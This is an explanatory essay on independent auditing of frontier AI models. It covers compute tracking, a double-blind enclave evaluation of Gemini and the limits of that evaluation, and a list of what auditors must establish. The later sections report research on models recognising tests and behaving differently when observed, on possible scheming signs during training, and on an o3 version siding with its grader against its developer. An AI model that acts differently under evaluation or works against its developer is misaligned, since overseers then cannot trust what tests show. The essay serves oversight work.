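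An auditor could look for undeclared models by tracking computing power, much as nuclear inspectors track uranium. Training a large model occupies many chips for a long time. If the auditor knew how many chips the company had and what each had been used for, a large block of unexplained time might reveal a hidden training run. This is technically difficult, and at the lower levels auditors will probably have to trust the company's figures. Brundage and colleagues also suggest sampling logs at random, comparing private documents with public ones, and protecting or even rewarding whistleblowers. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they want the auditor to count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

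### How Google's test worked

Deeper access makes companies worry about theft, and evaluators need to keep their test questions secret. Evaluators who test a commercial model through its ordinary interface have to send the company their questions. The company might then train later models on them, deliberately or by accident, and a good score would mean little. The company could instead give evaluators the model's *weights*, the numbers produced by training that determine how it behaves. Companies rarely do this because anyone with the weights could copy the model.

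In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a way to avoid both risks. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares it to keeping exam questions from a student. AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without showing Google the questions or receiving the model's weights. The questions came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by MLCommons, and no model had processed them before. They covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions about harmful content in Singapore.

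*Double Blind Evals*, a joint technical report by Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), describes the test, which runs in a *secure enclave*, a sealed computing environment whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to sign messages. Outsiders can check the signatures against the manufacturer's certificates to confirm that they came from a genuine chip. The chip makes a new memory encryption key each time the enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops.

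Encryption wouldn't protect the questions if the enclave ran a program that sent them to Google. Each side therefore requests a signed fingerprint of the enclave's software before uploading anything. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the software, so altering the software would change it. If the fingerprint matches the one both sides expect, they know which program will handle their secrets.

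Trask and colleagues illustrate this with two millionaires who want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a program that compares two numbers, outputs which is larger, deletes everything and shuts down. Each checks the enclave's fingerprint and then enters their balance. The arrangement works because both can read the program beforehand.

An AI test is harder because the code may also contain trade secrets. Google might not want to show AVERI exactly how it runs Gemini, and an evaluator might want to hide how it grades answers. In the method's full design, each side can black out parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list. The list could include adding two numbers, but not sending data over the internet. An evaluator could then approve code it can't fully read, knowing the code has no way to leak the questions.

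The remaining steps are simpler:

1. Google and the evaluator upload the model, the questions and their code to the enclave.
2. Each side reviews what it can see of the other's code, and nothing runs until both approve.
3. The enclave puts the questions to the model and releases the results to whichever side the two have agreed should receive them.
4. The enclave shuts down.

In the pilot, AVERI encrypted the questions, and only AVERI decrypted and graded Gemini's answers. Google could not see the questions or the answers, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* by OpenMined, the nonprofit that wrote the coordinating software.

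The public learned how the test worked but not how well Gemini did. According to MINT Research, AVERI gave Google a confidential report with written findings and a few figures, and nobody published a safety score. AVERI took no payment for the work. It refuses cash from leading AI companies but accepts free use of models from several of them, including Google DeepMind.

### Where Google still had to be trusted

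The pilot is good evidence that a company and an outside evaluator can run a real test while both keep their secrets. A 2024 trial with Anthropic and the British institute had used only the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of public data. But Trask and colleagues openly describe where the 2026 pilot fell short of the full design.

AVERI couldn't inspect all the code because some of Google's software for running Gemini was proprietary, and replacing it with openly available parts would have taken too much engineering. The approved list was therefore incomplete, and AVERI accepted the remaining risk.

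The fingerprint also proved less than it could have. Anyone can read the source code of the enclave's operating system, and outsiders had validated its build process. But nobody outside Google could rebuild a particular version and get the same fingerprint, because Google's private signing keys go into each build. Google's own services also signed and checked the report of what software was running.

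Google, the company under test, also ran the cloud service that hosted the enclave. Trask and colleagues explain that an enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer don't collude. The chips came from Intel and NVIDIA, which gave AVERI some protection, but an enclave on another company's cloud would have given it more. The hardware is also imperfect. *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, a Google Research post about a different system, acknowledges that its proof is "subject to known weaknesses" in current enclaves.

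None of this suggests that Google cheated, and it had little reason to cheat on a test whose result it didn't have to publish. A company would have more reason to cheat on an audit that could delay an important product.

The pilot was also a narrow test of safety. MLCommons warns that a good AILuminate result means "simply that we have not identified critical safety weaknesses", not that the model is safe. A sealed test also doesn't establish by itself that the tested model is the one customers use. An auditor could check this by statistically comparing the two models' answers, which Brundage and colleagues include in moderate assurance. Looking for riskier models elsewhere in the company would take a much broader audit.

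Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was a cheap model that had been on general release for more than a year and fitted on a single chip. The largest models need many linked chips, and Trask and colleagues plan to try linked chips next. They expect the encryption to slow the computing by less than 5 percent. They found that the main obstacles were legal agreements and code review.

In the pilot, Google and AVERI kept secrets from each other, and the public saw neither the questions nor the result. The method would be most useful to the people exposed to a risk if both sides agreed before the test to publish the score, whatever it was, along with the signed proof of what ran. The company couldn't then keep a bad score private, and readers wouldn't have to rely entirely on the evaluator's word.

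### Models that recognize tests

In Gujarat, a factory could turn on its pollution controls for the day of the auditor's visit. An AI model might also behave better during an inspection, even if everyone at the company is honest, because models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of tests and of real use and asked which were which. Given one record of each kind, a model would rate the test as more test-like 76 to 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Among the commercial models, each company's newest did best. The British institute also measures this ability, as Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) describe in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*.

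Recognizing a test matters only if the model then acts differently, and the evidence on that is mixed. In *Value Leakage* (2026), the measured bias fell sharply in almost all models when researchers told them that a prompt was part of an evaluation. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found little change in behaviour when models said they were being tested. The effect probably depends on the model and on what the test measures.

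The uncertainty has already affected outside evaluators. In October 2025, Fortune reported that Apollo Research couldn't rule out that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low deception rates were partly due to the model recognizing tests. The next year, an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model because the model so often mentioned being tested, according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026). *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* identifies the evaluator as Apollo and argues that the episode got too little attention. Apollo's refusal was more informative than a clean report would have been, because it showed that the available tests couldn't answer the question.

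Auditors also can't rely on a model's output to show whether it has detected a possible test. In *User Awareness in Frontier Models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues told models that they were talking to particular people. Claude's confidence that it would act as it had said was 1.4 percentage points lower on average when the user was presented as a well-known AI researcher. The effects were small overall but larger for a few people who work on AI safety. Most of the newest models hardly ever mentioned the person or the possibility of a test in their reasoning, yet their behaviour still changed. An auditor who logs in under their own name may therefore see slightly different behaviour from what the public sees.

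In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies. Chiodo wants auditors to sample models when the models don't detect that they're being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies that samples of ordinary use don't help people anticipate new problems. Both are right, because records of ordinary use can show how a model has behaved but not what it would do in a rare and dangerous situation.

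Evidence from inside the model might help. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognized a test. They then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. An evaluator needs access to the model's internals to do this, but Google's pilot kept the weights from AVERI. In principle, an enclave could run approved code that examines the weights without revealing them.

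Apollo also wants outsiders to examine how companies train their models. In July 2026 it argued that signs of scheming might appear midway through training but no longer be visible in the final version, which is the one everyone tests. It proposed giving assessors access to earlier versions, training data and records of how the developer responded to warning signs. MINT Research describes an Apollo experiment that compared versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of training and found a change that testing only one version would have missed. In one scenario, a late version sided with its grader against the developer's wishes 87 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for an earlier version.

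### What an intermediary has to establish

Seeing every test result doesn't settle what the results mean. Before an intermediary's word can replace sight of the evidence, it has to establish six things:

1. The company's evidence is true. The intermediary, or someone else the company didn't choose, has to repeat a random sample of the tests and measurements.
2. The evidence is complete. The auditor needs a total that the company can't easily falsify, such as its computing power, to compare with the models and training runs it has declared. Random checks of logs and protection for whistleblowers can catch smaller omissions.
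3. The system under test is the one that creates the risk. This takes signed proof that the same model and software are running in the test and in actual use, renewed after every important change.
4. The system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. No one can fully prove this yet. Records of ordinary use, evidence from inside the model and its training history can all support the claim, and the intermediary should say which of them it had.
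5. The company didn't shape the conclusion. Readers need to know who paid, what the terms were, which requests the company refused and what kind of material it cut.
6. Other experts would interpret the evidence in the same way. A second team, chosen by neither the company nor the first team, has to see the same material and be free to publish its disagreements.
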